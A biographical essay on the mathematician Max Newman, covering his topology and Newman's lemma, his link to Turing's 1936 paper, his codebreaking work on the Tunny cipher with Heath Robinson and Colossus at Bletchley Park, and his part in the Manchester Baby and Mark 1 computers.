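# Max Newman: topologist, codebreaker and computing pioneer

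## Cambridge: topology, logic and the teaching of Turing

Maxwell Herman Alexander Newman (1897–1984), known as Max, was a British mathematician. He worked mainly in topology, the study of the properties of shapes that survive bending and stretching. He taught at Cambridge before joining Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in 1942, where he later ran a section that used machines to attack a German teleprinter cipher. From 1945 to 1964 he was Fielden professor of mathematics at Manchester University, where he started a computer project and brought in Alan Turing. They had known each other since 1935, when Turing attended Newman's Cambridge lectures on logic and learned of the problem that led him to the universal machine.

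Newman went to St John's College, Cambridge, on a scholarship in 1915. In 1916 he took a first in part one of the mathematical tripos, the Cambridge degree examination, and changed his name from Neumann; his father was German. War work, partly as an army paymaster and partly as a schoolmaster, kept him away until 1919, and he graduated in 1921. According to Wylie and Good (2004), in *Newman [formerly Neumann], Maxwell Herman Alexander*, he spent 1922–23 in Vienna, became a fellow of St John's in 1923 and a university lecturer in 1927, and held a Rockefeller fellowship in 1928–29 at Princeton, where he worked with the American topologist J. W. Alexander. MacTutor's *Maxwell Herman Alexander Newman* says the strongest influence on him in Vienna was Kurt Reidemeister. The Reidemeister moves are three simple moves that turn any drawing of a knot into any other drawing of the same knot, and Newman's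 own best-known work is similar in style. He was elected a Fellow of the Royal Society on 16 March 1939, according to the Society's *Maxwell Herman Alexander Newman*, and published his only book, *Elements of the Topology of Plane Sets of Points*, the same year. He received medals from the Royal Society and the London Mathematical Society much later.

### Topology by moves

Newman was the first British mathematician to work in combinatorial topology, according to his obituary in The Times, *Max Newman*. Combinatorial topologists cut a shape into simple pieces (points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts) and study how the pieces fit together. In an expository article, *The Combinatory Method in Analysis Situs*, he illustrated the aim with a disc with a hole in it. Stretching the disc can give its two rims almost any form, but there will still be two of them, so the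 number of rims is an invariant. The main problem, which he described as unsolved, was to find conditions that determine whether one shape can be deformed into another.

A square with corners A, B, C and D can be cut into two triangles along the diagonal AC or along the diagonal BD. Neither cutting refines the other, but both belong to the same square, so a theory that works from the pieces needs a rule for treating them as equivalent. The older rule used subdivision, in which the existing pieces are cut into smaller ones. Joining E, the point where the diagonals cross, to all four corners gives four triangles that subdivide both cuttings. The two cuttings therefore have a common subdivision and count as equivalent.

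This works, but it is awkward to prove things with. There is no limit to the ways of subdividing even one triangle: one new point will do, or a ragged mesh of a thousand. To show that some quantity is a genuine invariant, a mathematician has to show that no subdivision whatever can change it. In 1928 Newman, in *Topological equivalence of complexes*, complained that this variety forced authors into long discussions of spheres and their intersections that had little to do with the matter in hand. His remedy, which he had first set out in two papers of 1926, was to allow only three kinds of elementary move. On a surface made of triangles they come to this:

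| Move | What happens | Corners | Edges | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Glue a triangle to the rim along one edge | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| 1 | Glue a triangle into a notch, along two neighbouring rim edges | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Undo either form of move 1 | reversed | reversed | reversed |
| 3 | Put a new corner inside a triangle and join it to the other three | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| 3 | Swap the diagonal of two adjoining triangles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
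| 3 | Remove a corner at which exactly three triangles meet | −1 | −3 | −2 |

The first two moves change the outline of the square, but to a topologist a square and a pentagon are the same shape. The third leaves the outline unchanged. Swapping the diagonal once turns the AC cutting into the BD cutting. Getting from the AC cutting to the four-triangle version takes two moves: placing E inside the triangle ABC, then swapping the edge AC for the edge ED.

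The last three columns of the table show the gain. For the square cut along AC, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of triangles is 4 − 5 + 2 = 1. Each change listed in the table leaves this total the same, so it is an invariant. The proof takes only a few sums and avoids having to consider ragged meshes.

In *n* dimensions, the third move uses simplexes, the simplest solid figures of each dimension (an edge, a triangle, a tetrahedron and so on), in place of triangles. It involves a simplex S of dimension *k* and a simplex T of dimension *n* − *k*, whose boundaries are written ∂S and ∂T. Where the complex contains the pieces formed by joining S to ∂T, the move replaces them with those formed by joining ∂S to T, provided that neither S nor T occurs anywhere else in the complex. On a surface, this is like placing a tetrahedron so that one, two or three of its faces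 lie against existing triangles, then exchanging those triangles for the tetrahedron's other faces.

Newman then redefined the basic terms around the moves. A simplex became a list of its corners, and a complex a collection of such lists. He called a complex an *n*-element (in effect, a solid ball) if moves could reduce it to a single simplex, and an *n*-sphere if it was the boundary of an (*n* + 1)-element. He defined a manifold, a space that looks like ordinary flat space near every point, by a condition on the simplexes that meet at each corner. The main theorem of the 1928 paper connects the new system to the old one. If two complexes break up into pieces that fit together in the same pattern, and one of them is a manifold, then so is the other, and moves can turn the first into the second however finely the inside of each piece has been cut. Ordinary subdivision is a special case. One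 of the three moves puts a new corner inside a triangle, which is the simplest subdivision, and Newman no longer needed to consider any others. Wylie and Good therefore go slightly too far when they write that none of the moves resembled subdivision.

Sources differ on how much of the later theory to credit to Newman. Topologists now call his third move a bistellar move, or a Pachner move after the German mathematician Udo Pachner. *Udo Pachner (1947-2002)* (2018) presents Pachner's theorem as an improvement on what Alexander and Newman had proved. They had connected equivalent complexes by "stellar" operations, which add a new point and join it to everything around it, or reverse such a step. There are infinitely many kinds of stellar operation, but only *d* + 1 kinds of Pachner move in dimension *d*. But Lickorish, in *Simplicial moves on complexes and manifolds*, credits the theorem for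 closed manifolds to Newman and Pachner together, and remarks that Newman had foreshadowed much of it. Lickorish has a good case on the definitions alone, because the bistellar move he defines is Newman's third move in modern notation.

The moves also had a more immediate influence on Henry Whitehead, a close friend of Newman's, who adapted them to more general spaces and so developed his "simple homotopy theory", according to a passage from Peter Hilton's obituary of Newman reproduced in the IEEE Computer Society's *Maxwell (Max) Herman Alexander Newman*. Hilton thought that Newman's motive had almost certainly been to prove the *Hauptvermutung*, the conjecture that any two triangulations of the same space have a common subdivision, which turned out to be false. A related question is whether two triangulations with a common subdivision always have one that can be reached from both by stellar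 subdivisions alone, adding points and never removing any. Lickorish believed this was still open when he wrote. Karim Adiprasito and Igor Pak have since proved that it is true for finite complexes, and Iannella and Weinstein (2026), in *Alexander's conjecture for infinite simplicial complexes*, extended their result to infinite ones.

In 1931 Newman proved a theorem about periodic transformations, which bring every point back to its starting place after a fixed number of repetitions. He showed that if a periodic transformation of a connected manifold moves any point, repeating it must at some stage carry some point at least a certain minimum distance from its start. This minimum is the same for all such transformations of a given manifold.

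### Newman's lemma

Newman returned to equivalence by moves in *On theories with a combinatorial definition of 'equivalence'* (1942), this time without reference to shapes. He examined when rules for rewriting expressions guarantee the same final result whichever choices are made along the way. In arithmetic, for example, (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) can become either 5 × (4 + 1) or (2 + 3) × 5, and both lead to 25.

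The answer, now called Newman's lemma or the diamond lemma, is that every expression has at most one final form if two conditions hold. First, every chain of rewriting steps must end. Second, whenever two different single steps lead away from one expression, further steps must be able to bring the two results together again. PlanetMath's *diamond lemma* states this as an equivalence: if all chains end, the second condition holds exactly when each expression has a unique final form.

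The second condition is not enough by itself. Take four expressions, a, b, c and d, with the steps b→a, b→c, c→b and c→d. From b one can step to a or to c, and c leads back through b to a, so the two branches can meet at a. Similarly, the two branches from c can meet at d. The condition therefore holds, yet b can end as a or as d, which are different final forms. This happens because the loop between b and c allows a chain of steps to run for ever.

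With the loop ruled out, the proof is short. Suppose an expression x can end in two different forms, p and q. Let y be the first step on the way to p, and z the first step on the way to q. The second condition gives some t that both y and z can reach, and t ends in some form r. So y can end as p or r, and z as q or r. Since p and q differ, r must differ from at least one of them, so y or z also has two final forms. The same argument then applies to that expression, to one of its successors, and so on forever. But endless chains are impossible, so x can have only one final form.

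With the lemma, anyone who designs rules for simplifying formulas has to check only single forks, not every pair of long chains. The lemma does not apply directly to Newman's own topological moves, because these can always be undone, so a chain of them can go on forever.

### The objection to Russell

Newman's interest in logic was much older than the lemma. In 1928 he published a reply to Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that perception tells us only about the structure of the physical world. On Russell's view, we know that things outside us stand in relations with a certain pattern, but not what the things or the relations are. Suppose all we know about three objects is that some relation puts them in a row. This is true of any three objects, because we can list their names in any order, and "comes earlier on this list" is such a relation. The same is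 true of every pattern, provided there are enough things to fill it, so knowing only the structure of the world tells us little more than how many things it contains. Russell could have avoided the objection by specifying which relations he meant, but then he would have been claiming to know more than structure. He conceded the point in a letter. Philosophers today direct the objection at structural realism, the view that science is right about the structure of the world but not about the nature of what it contains. A common reply is that only "real" or "natural" relations should count, and the critics then ask, as Newman did, how we know which ones those are. William Demopoulos helped to revive the argument in the 1980s, and the *Papers of Max Newman* at St John's College, Cambridge, list a letter from him to Newman's son among the documents on Russell.

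### Turing and the decision problem

In the spring of 1935 Turing, then 22 and newly a fellow of King's College, attended Newman's advanced course on the foundations of mathematics. One of its topics was the decision problem, which David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed in 1928. The problem is whether there is a definite procedure that can tell, in a finite number of steps, whether any given statement in first-order logic is provable. First-order logic is the language of statements built from words such as "not", "and", "every" and "some".

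A positive answer could be proved by producing the procedure. A negative answer is harder to prove, because the proof has to rule out all procedures, including those nobody has thought of, and this requires an exact definition of a procedure. In 1935 there was no agreed definition. According to the usual story, Newman spoke in his lecture of a "mechanical process", meaning a method that a person can follow without using judgement, and Turing took the word "mechanical" literally.

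The story rests on Newman's own recollection in a 1975 interview, forty years after the event. *Was the Manchester Baby conceived at Bletchley Park?* (Anderson, 2007) prints the passage, in which Newman hedges repeatedly. He thinks he said that a constructive process is a purely mechanical one, and then adds, "I may even have said a machine can do it." It is fairly certain that he lectured on the subject and that Turing was there, but his exact words are uncertain and it would be unwise to rely much on them.

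Turing imagined a device with a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a scanner that looks at one square at a time. The scanner can print a symbol, erase one or move one square along, and it is always in one of a finite number of states. A table specifies what it does next, given its current state and the symbol in view. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, works through Turing's first example, which has four states and starts on a blank tape. In state *a* the machine prints 0, moves right and goes into state *b*. In *b* it moves right and goes into *c*. In *c* it prints 1, moves right and goes into *d*, and in *d* it moves right and returns to *a*. It prints 0 1 0 1 for ever, with a blank square between digits. Turing argued that for anything a human clerk can calculate by rule, there is a machine of this kind that can calculate it too.

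Turing's universal machine is itself a Turing machine. The table that governs any such machine is finite, so it can be coded as a row of symbols and written on a tape. Turing designed one fixed table that makes its machine read such a row and do whatever the coded machine would have done. Switching to a different computation therefore requires changing only what is on the tape. Copeland traces the modern computer's stored program to this idea.

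Turing resolved the decision problem at the end of his paper. He had proved that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0. He then showed how to write down, for any machine, a statement of first-order logic that is provable exactly when that machine prints a 0 at some point. A procedure for deciding whether each such statement is provable would therefore also decide whether each machine ever prints a 0, so no such procedure can exist.

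Turing gave Newman a draft in the middle of April 1936, and Newman read it about a month later. According to Anderson, he did not believe it at first because he thought it must be possible to build a machine that could do more than Turing's. Soon after he was convinced that Turing was right, a paper arrived from Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, who had reached the same result earlier by a very different route. This put publication at risk. *Max Newman* (Communications of the ACM, 2013) reports that Newman pressed the London Mathematical Society to take Turing's paper anyway, and *Colossus Origins and Originators* adds that he helped with the final drafting. The society received "On Computable Numbers" on 28 May and printed it in two parts, in November and December 1936.

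Three days after the paper was submitted, Newman wrote to Church asking for help in getting Turing to Princeton. He said that Turing's work was "entirely independent", done "without any supervision or criticism from anyone", and that Turing ought to meet the leading people in the field so that he would not become "a confirmed solitary". This is hard to reconcile with MacTutor's suggestion that Turing might not have done the work at all without Newman's encouragement. Newman did have a reason to stress Turing's independence, since Church had reached the result first and might have doubted it. Still, the letter dates from the time and fits the other evidence that Newman supplied the problem, and perhaps a suggestive word, saw nothing until the draft was complete, and then gave Turing considerable help.

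Turing sailed in September 1936 and took a doctorate under Church in 1938. Newman was also at Princeton in 1937–38, when he made the first of his two attempts on the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about recognising spheres. By then he had taught others who would work in computing. An article in Communications of the ACM names Maurice Wilkes, Tom Kilburn, Geoff Tootill and David Rees, the last three of whom later went to Manchester.

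After war broke out, Turing worked at Bletchley Park while Newman stayed in Cambridge, and they continued to discuss logic by letter. Copeland prints Turing's letters to Newman from about 1940, in which Turing expands on his doctoral thesis. Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and Turing had asked in the thesis how far one could get by repeatedly adding new axioms. In 1942 they published a joint paper, "A Formal Theorem in Church's Theory of Types", about a logical system that sorts objects into levels. Newman left for Bletchley too at the end of that August.

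## Bletchley Park: attacking the Tunny cipher by machine

By the spring of 1942 Newman was thinking about war work. His close friend, the physicist Patrick Blackett, recommended him to the Director of Naval Intelligence. Churchill College's *Cambridge Alumni for Codebreakers event 2022* (2022) describes Blackett's part in the recruitment as important. Newman was cautious because he wanted to be sure that the work would be interesting as well as useful. His father was a German whom the British had interned as an enemy alien in the First World War and who had then gone back to Germany. This might have kept Newman out of secret work, but by the summer the authorities had decided that it need not. The codebreaker F. L. Lucas invited him to work on the Enigma cipher machine, but Newman chose John Tiltman's group, which was working on a different cipher called Tunny. He arrived at Bletchley Park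 on 31 August.

Some accounts still connect Newman with Enigma, and the IEEE Computer Society biography mistakenly lists the Bombe, the machine that attacked Enigma, among those in his section. He did visit the Enigma huts to see where machines might help, after Edward Travis, the head of Bletchley Park, made him responsible for research on codebreaking machinery in general in February 1943. Gordon Welchman took over this duty in September.

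### The cipher

The Lorenz company made Tunny, a machine that German signals units attached to their teleprinters. Hitler and the high command used it to communicate with army group commanders. A teleprinter sends each character as five bits. J, for example, is 11010. Tunny added a second character, the key, one bit at a time, with equal bits giving 0 and different bits giving 1. If the key character was M (00111), J became Q (11101). Adding M to Q gives J again, so a second machine producing the same key could decipher the message.

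Twelve wheels produced the key, each with a ring of small cams that the operator could set to give a 0 or a 1. Five of the wheels, the chi wheels, had 41, 31, 29, 26 and 23 positions. Each supplied one bit of a character, and all five moved on one place after every character of the message. Another five, the psi wheels, supplied a second character, which the machine added to the first to make the key. The psi wheels moved irregularly. After each character, the last two wheels, the motor wheels, determined whether all five psi wheels moved on or stood still.

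To read a message, the codebreakers needed each wheel's cam pattern and starting position. At this stage most of the patterns stayed the same for a month, but the starting positions changed with each message. Bill Tutte, a young Cambridge chemist who had turned to mathematics, worked out the structure of the machine in January 1942 without seeing one. He worked from two messages that a careless operator had sent with the same key. Adding two such messages cancels the key and leaves the sum of two German texts, which a codebreaker can separate by guessing words.

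Copeland writes in *Colossus* that Bletchley Park first read current Tunny traffic in July 1942. The Testery, a new section under Major Ralph Tester, then did the routine work by hand. Wylie and Good write that Newman joined it, felt that he was no good at the work and disliked it. The hand methods depended on a feel for language, which was not among his talents. At the end of October 1942, German operators stopped transmitting letters that indicated the starting positions and instead sent only a number that referred to a printed list. The codebreakers could still read messages that shared a key, but they had no way to read a message that had its own key.

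### Tutte's statistical method

In November Tutte found one. It required the wheel patterns, which the codebreakers could still get from messages with a shared key, and it used differencing, a trick Turing had introduced in July. Differencing replaces each bit in a stream with the sum of that bit and the next, so 01001 becomes 1101. A 1 marks a change and a 0 marks a repeat. Codes and Ciphers' *Welcome to Anoraks Corner* shows a message whose letter counts look almost random even after the chi wheels' contribution is removed, and the pattern appears only with differencing.

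The weakness lay in the psi wheels. Whenever they stood still, they repeated their last character, and differencing turned the repeat into 0s. The Germans had guarded against this, but only for each wheel separately. On the settings then in use, the psi wheels moved after about 71% of characters, and when a wheel moved, its bit changed about 70% of the time. The bit therefore changed after about half of all characters (0.71 × 0.70), so the differenced bits of a single wheel showed no excess of 0s.

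Adding two psi wheels together restores the pattern. Their differenced sum is 0 if both bits change or neither does. This is always the case when the wheels stand still (29% of the time) and is the case 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) when they move, so the sum is 0 about 70% of the time overall. German text has a similar bias, partly because operators repeated punctuation and shift characters. In a sample of messages, the differenced sum of the first two bits of the text was 0 in 63% of places.

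If the codebreaker removes the right chi contribution from the ciphertext, the psi part plus the text part remains. This sum is 0 when both parts are 0 or both are 1, which happens 0.70 × 0.63 + 0.30 × 0.37, or 55%, of the time. *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park* (2015) gives the same figure. Good, Michie and Timms, all from Newman's section, wrote this internal history in 1945. The 55% comes from one sample, and the true figure varied with the wheel patterns and the text.

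The codebreaker added together the first two bits of every ciphertext character, differenced the result, and did the same for the first two chi wheels from a trial pair of starting positions. The codebreaker then counted the places where the two streams agreed, and repeated the count for all 41 × 31 = 1,271 pairs of positions. In a message of 5,000 characters, a wrong pair should score about 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 35. The right pair should score about 2,750, or seven standard deviations more. The highest-scoring wrong pair would usually reach only about 2,615, so the right one is easy to recognise. With 1,500 characters, the gap falls below four standard deviations, and there is a real risk that a wrong pair will score highest. Similar counts then gave the other three chi wheels, and the psi and motor wheels came afterwards.

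The difficulty was the amount of counting, since checking 5,000 characters at each of 1,271 settings takes more than six million comparisons. Tutte's colleagues shortened the work by writing the message into a grid of 31 by 41 squares and adding up rows or columns, but this still left, by a rough estimate, nearly 100,000 small steps. At one step a second, a clerk who never paused or made a mistake would need 27 hours to find the positions of two of the twelve wheels. In March 1943 Newman put the average traffic at about 50 messages a day.

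### Heath Robinson

Tutte later recalled explaining his method in a colleague's office where Newman happened to be. Newman saw that electronic counters could do the work. He knew of those C. E. Wynn-Williams had built in Cambridge before the war to count alpha particles. In December 1942 his superiors gave him the job of developing a machine.

The machine started work in June 1943. Its operators, members of the Women's Royal Naval Service (Wrens), named it Heath Robinson after a cartoonist who drew absurd contraptions. It used two loops of punched paper tape, one carrying the message and the other the wheel patterns. Photoelectric cells read both tapes at up to 2,000 characters a second. A unit designed by Tommy Flowers of the Post Office combined the signals, and Wynn-Williams's counter tallied the results. Because the loops differed in length, their alignment changed with each pass, testing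 a new setting.

This worked only if the tapes stayed exactly in step, and they tended to stretch. The sprocket wheel that drove each tape was six inches from the point where the cells read it, and the tape could stretch enough over that distance to spoil the alignment. The machine had no printer at first, so two operators had to copy down figures as they flashed past. A single character missing from a tape ruined the run. In its first three months the section never placed the wheels of more than three messages in a week, and it eventually spent about half its working time on checks. The Testery watched with some amusement. Good and his co-authors nevertheless thought that Heath Robinson had been decisive, because it let the section test techniques and learn what a better machine would need.

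### Colossus

Flowers already had a better machine in mind. Before the war he had used thousands of valves (vacuum tubes) in experimental telephone equipment and found that they were reliable if they were not repeatedly switched on and off. Few other engineers believed this. On 1 March 1943 Newman reported to Travis that Flowers was proposing a machine with no moving tape. It would hold both the message and the wheels on about 5,000 valves, which would give off as much heat as eight electric fires. Newman called it "basically the right sort of approach" and recommended building it alongside the tape machine. By 12 March Flowers had changed the plan so that the message would stay on tape and only the wheels would be electronic.

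Tommy Flowers and his team at Dollis Hill, the Post Office's research station in London, built Colossus in about ten months. The wheel patterns now existed only as electrical signals, timed by the sprocket holes in the message tape, so they stayed in step with the tape even if it stretched or slowed down. Colossus read 5,000 characters a second, printed its scores automatically, and could stop in the middle of a run and switch to any setting.

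For the 5,000-character message, the 1,271 counts would take Heath Robinson about 53 minutes and Colossus about 21, excluding the pauses between counts. From the second machine onwards, Colossus could test five settings at once, which cuts the time to just over four minutes. This agrees with Good and colleagues' figure of a twelve-and-a-half-fold gain in speed over Heath Robinson.

Sources date the first installation to December 1943 or early 1944. The machine passed its first trial runs on 8 December, but the internal history records its arrival at Bletchley Park in February, so some writers have probably mistaken the trials for the delivery. The machine immediately more than doubled the section's output. Newman's superiors ordered more in March, and Dollis Hill promised a second by 1 June, which started work at eight that morning.

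By then Bletchley Park depended on the machines. In December 1943 the Germans had added an attachment that made the psi wheels' movement depend partly on the message itself. Two messages with the same starting positions no longer had the same key, so the old hand method of getting into the traffic stopped working. Newman's section now had to find the chi patterns as well as the starting positions. It passed the partly stripped messages to the Testery, which worked out the psi and motor wheels by hand. From the summer of 1944 the Germans changed all the patterns every day. Flowers's team had designed Colossus to find starting positions, but the codebreakers discovered that it could also help find patterns.

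### Running the Newmanry

Newman's section, called the Newmanry, began in 1943 with Newman, one other codebreaker (Donald Michie), two engineers and 16 Wrens. By May 1945 it had 26 codebreakers, 28 engineers, 273 Wrens and ten Colossi. In the last week of March 1945 it found the starting positions of the chi wheels for 358 messages.

Communications of the ACM reports that Michie remembered Newman as a man with patriarchal authority who behaved like "a vehicle without reverse gear". Newman demanded the impossible and generally got it. He also wanted his staff to tell him when they thought he was wrong. He left the details to people he trusted and dealt with the larger plan, which Michie says they often knew nothing about. Michie admired him and was very young at the time, but the internal history describes similar habits. The codebreakers changed jobs every week or so, took turns at research,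 and wrote up their ideas in shared logs. They discussed new methods at a weekly "Tea Party".

The Wrens had less freedom. Nearly all were between 17½ and 20, and none had studied mathematics at university. They worked in fixed shifts at fixed jobs, and most could not follow the mathematics in the research logs. In January 1945 the section set up an education committee of four men and 14 Wrens to organise lectures and seminars, which people attended in their own time. Several Wrens showed a talent for codebreaking, and the engineers trained others to test the machines.

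### Who deserves the credit for Colossus

Older accounts tend to give Newman and Turing too much credit for Colossus. According to the catalogue of Newman's papers at St John's College, Cambridge, he designed and built electronic machines with Turing, culminating in Colossus. According to the University of Manchester's *Professor M.H.A. (Max) Newman*, he and his collaborators, including Flowers, produced its specification together. But Good and colleagues wrote that Colossus was "entirely the idea of Mr Flowers". Two of them had worked closely with Newman and had good reason to praise him, so their testimony in favour of an outsider carries weight.

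Turing's contribution was indirect. According to a passage of the same history, transcribed by Codes and Ciphers, nearly all the later statistical methods were based on his technique of differencing. He also suggested that Newman ask Flowers for help with Heath Robinson. But he was in the United States from November 1942 until March 1943. Colossus used Tutte's method, and Flowers said in old age that Turing had contributed nothing to the machine's design.

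How much Newman helped Flowers is harder to settle. Flowers remembered building Colossus in the face of scepticism and without Bletchley Park's agreement. Newman's reports of March 1943 do not fit this well, since in them he recommended the project and asked for priority in the supply of valves. His main objection to the first design, also in the reports, was that it lacked flexibility. J. A. Reeds, who edited the reports for publication, suspects that the valves could not have held enough of a long message for the more complicated counts. Flowers's second plan removed the objection, so Newman may have had some influence on the design. But Newman gave priority to the tape machine, and in the late summer of 1943, with Colossus still unfinished, Bletchley Park ordered twelve more Robinsons, so Flowers had good reason to feel that few people there were counting on him.

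Recent writers have given more of the credit to Flowers. IEEE Computer Society (2018) credits him and his engineers, and in October 2025 a Guardian article presented him as the neglected hero of Bletchley Park. When Spicer (2025), a museum curator, shared the article with historians of computing, Thomas Haigh replied that it attacked the myth of Turing as a lone genius by turning Flowers into another one. James Sumner added that journalists kept rediscovering Flowers although he had received many honours. Haigh (2025), in *Tommy Flowers*, also complained that the journalist had relied more on a telephone call with an elderly niece than on professional scholarship. Haigh and Mark Priestley have argued that Colossus was neither programmable nor a computer. Flowers himself made no great claims on that point. English Heritage's *FLOWERS, Tommy (1905–1998)* quotes him using a comparison with the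 work of Stephenson, the railway pioneer, to describe how far Colossus resembled a modern computer.

Haigh is right that the credit does not belong to a single inventor. Tutte supplied the method and Flowers the machine. Newman saw that a machine could make the method practical, got the first one built despite its faults, and organised the people who used both machines to produce a steady supply of readable messages.

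When the war ended, his staff gave him a silver tankard inscribed "To MHAN from the Newmanry, 1943–45". In 1946 the government offered him an OBE, a fairly junior honour, and he turned it down as derisory. Turing had received the same award six months earlier, which Newman described as the "ludicrous treatment of Turing".

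## Manchester: the computer, the department and the return to topology

Newman resigned his Cambridge posts in September 1945 to succeed Louis Mordell as Fielden professor of mathematics at Manchester. According to Communications of the ACM, he wanted to establish a department as good as any in the country and to build a computer. He thought Cambridge was the wrong place for a computer. His friend Patrick Blackett, the professor of physics at Manchester, had pressed him to apply, but Newman's wife, Lyn, resisted the move for about a fortnight in February 1945. By her account, which Anderson quotes, Blackett won the argument by saying that if Newman preferred a back seat in Cambridge, someone else would gladly step in.

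### Planning a computer

Two codebreakers from the Newmanry, Jack Good and David Rees, joined Newman at Manchester. In August 1945 Newman asked for the material from two complete Colossus machines, in a form that nobody would recognise, and on 7 December a lorry and trailer delivered between seven and nine tons of components to the university.

On 8 February 1946 Newman wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann, who was starting a computer project at Princeton. He said he had decided about eighteen months earlier, when he knew nothing of the American work, to set up a machine unit when he "got out". That was around August 1944, when Colossus had been at Bletchley Park for half a year. He called himself a complete beginner with "certain relevant experience", and asked von Neumann not to put two and two together too accurately. The letter is good evidence that his interest in building a computer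 came from Colossus rather than from the American work.

The university supported the plan but would not pay for it, so Newman applied to the Royal Society, as Blackett had suggested. The society granted £20,000 for construction and £3,000 a year for five years for salaries, or £35,000 in all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing* dates the approval to July 1946, but Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing*, give May. The advisory committee of five included Newman's friends Blackett and Whitehead, as well as Sir Charles Darwin, director of the National Physical Laboratory, which was planning its own computer, the ACE, to Turing's design. Newman proposed to study what computers could do for pure mathematics. According to the University of Manchester's *The Mathematics Department and the Mark 1*, this was partly to get round the objection that the government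 was already paying for one computer.

Newman wanted to copy a machine that others were already building rather than invent a new one, so that he could start experiments soon. Rees went to a summer course on computer design in Philadelphia, and Newman visited von Neumann's group in the autumn and chose their design. The design depended on the Selectron, a memory tube that the Radio Corporation of America hoped to have ready in six months but that was still not quite ready two years later.

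Newman also needed an engineer. In his application he had written that success would depend largely on finding the right one, and had offered a salary of up to £800. Freddie Williams, a radar expert at the Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE) in Malvern, was looking for new work after the war. In the summer of 1946 he had begun trying to store digits on a cathode-ray tube, the kind used in early television sets. Manchester's chair of electro-technics had just fallen vacant, and Newman and Blackett sat on the committee that appointed Williams to it. Williams arrived in December with his assistant, Tom Kilburn, whom TRE continued to pay. Kilburn had attended Newman's lectures at Cambridge, and remembered that a term spent proving that two and two are four had left him "rather cold".

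### The stored program and the Baby

Colossus's operators had to change plugs and switches to give it a new kind of job. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions as numbers in the same changeable memory as its data, so its users can give it a new job by entering different numbers, and the machine can alter its own instructions as it runs. Turing's universal machine works the same way, but with a tape instead of electronic memory.

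Newman explained the idea to the Royal Society on 4 March 1948, in a talk quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He described the memory as a set of numbered "houses", each holding one number. If 4 means "add", the instruction 11, 13, 27, 4 makes the machine add the numbers in houses 11 and 13 and put the sum in house 27. Most real machines, he said, would fetch the number in house 11 into a register called an accumulator, add the number in house 13, and send the result to house 27. Each of these three steps needs only one address. The machine normally takes its instructions in order, but a test instruction can send it elsewhere in the list if a condition holds, for instance that the number in the accumulator is negative. A program can therefore repeat a few instructions thousands of times and stop when it has finished.

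The memory was the hard part. In a cathode-ray tube, an electron beam leaves small patches of charge on the screen, and patches of two different shapes, such as a dot and a dash, can represent 0 and 1. When the beam passes over a patch again, a metal plate against the screen picks up a voltage that shows which digit is there. But the charge leaks away in about a fifth of a second, according to ETHW's *Manchester University "Baby" Computer and its Derivatives, 1948-1951*, so Williams made the circuit read every digit and write it back before it faded. Copeland and Proudfoot point out that Turing had proposed much the same thing in his ACE report of 1945. The main rival was the mercury delay line, in which digits travel as pulses of sound along a tube of mercury. The machine has to wait for the right digit to come round, whereas an electron beam can go straight to any spot on the screen. Williams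 and Kilburn could store a single digit in the autumn of 1946 and 2,048 a year later.

They built the Manchester Baby to find out whether the memory would work inside a computer. Its main store held 32 words of 32 binary digits each, and a word could be a number or an instruction. The accumulator could only subtract, but it could still add two numbers, because subtracting both from zero gives minus their sum, and subtracting that from zero gives the sum.

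Kilburn wrote the first program, which ran on 21 June 1948. It was 17 instructions long according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and 25 according to ETHW. It found the largest proper factor of a number by trying every smaller number, from the largest down, and divided by repeated subtraction. For 2¹⁸, or 262,144, it worked down from 262,143 to 131,072, which took 52 minutes and about 130,000 trials and 3.5 million operations. The answer is obviously half of 262,144, and Turing's former colleagues at the National Physical Laboratory greeted the news "with hilarity". The sum was still a good test, because the correct answer was known and a single wrong digit in the memory could have spoiled the result.

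### Turing's arrival and the Mersenne primes

Turing, tired of delays to the ACE, had gone back to King's College for a year when Newman offered him a readership at Manchester. He took it up in September or October 1948, depending on the source. His salary was the first large payment from the Royal Society grant. His title was deputy director of the Royal Society Computing Machine Laboratory, which consisted of the room where the Baby stood and had no known director. Before he arrived, he had asked for the Baby's instruction codes and sent the engineers a long-division program, which Geoff Tootill, another engineer on loan from TRE, had to correct.

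Newman, meanwhile, had chosen a problem in pure mathematics for the machine: the search for Mersenne primes, which are primes one less than a power of two. For example, 2⁵ − 1 = 31 is a Mersenne prime, but 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 is not, since it equals 23 × 89. Newman and Turing began preparing for the search in the summer of 1948, and their program ran in April 1949 on the Manchester Mark 1, the Baby's enlarged successor. The Mark 1 had words of 40 binary digits, but the largest prime then known, 2¹²⁷ − 1, has 127, so the program had to split each number over several words and carry from one to the next.

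The search found no new primes, but it probably influenced the machine's design. According to the University of Manchester, the engineers might otherwise have provided fewer instructions for handling double-length numbers. Newman is also named, with Williams, Kilburn and others, on a June 1949 patent for what programmers now call index registers. The machine adds the number in such a register to the address in an instruction, so a program can apply the same instruction to each item in a list without rewriting the instruction. The idea came out of an hour's discussion, and nobody could later remember who had suggested it.

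### Who led the project?

The Baby is usually credited to Williams and Kilburn. BCS's *Manchester's place in computing history marked*, a report on the unveiling of two commemorative plaques, states that they began it in 1946. Brian Napper defends this view in the University of Manchester's *Newman's Contribution to the Mark 1 Machines*. TRE supplied nearly all the parts and paid Kilburn and Tootill, while Newman's grant went largely unspent until October 1948, when the Baby was already working. Napper thinks Newman was counting on the Selectron until at least autumn 1947.

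Anderson argues that there was only ever one project and that Newman led it. On this view Newman found the money, helped to choose the engineer and left the design to him, as he had done at Bletchley Park. In his application Newman had assumed that an engineer would work out the details, and in December 1948 he reported that the design had been "naturally placed" in Williams's hands. Anderson also disputes the point about money. He estimates that in its first year the project took about £850 from the grant, mostly for Rees's trip and for replacing staff in the mathematics department, and about £600 from TRE. These figures are rough, but they show that Newman was spending money on computing from the start.

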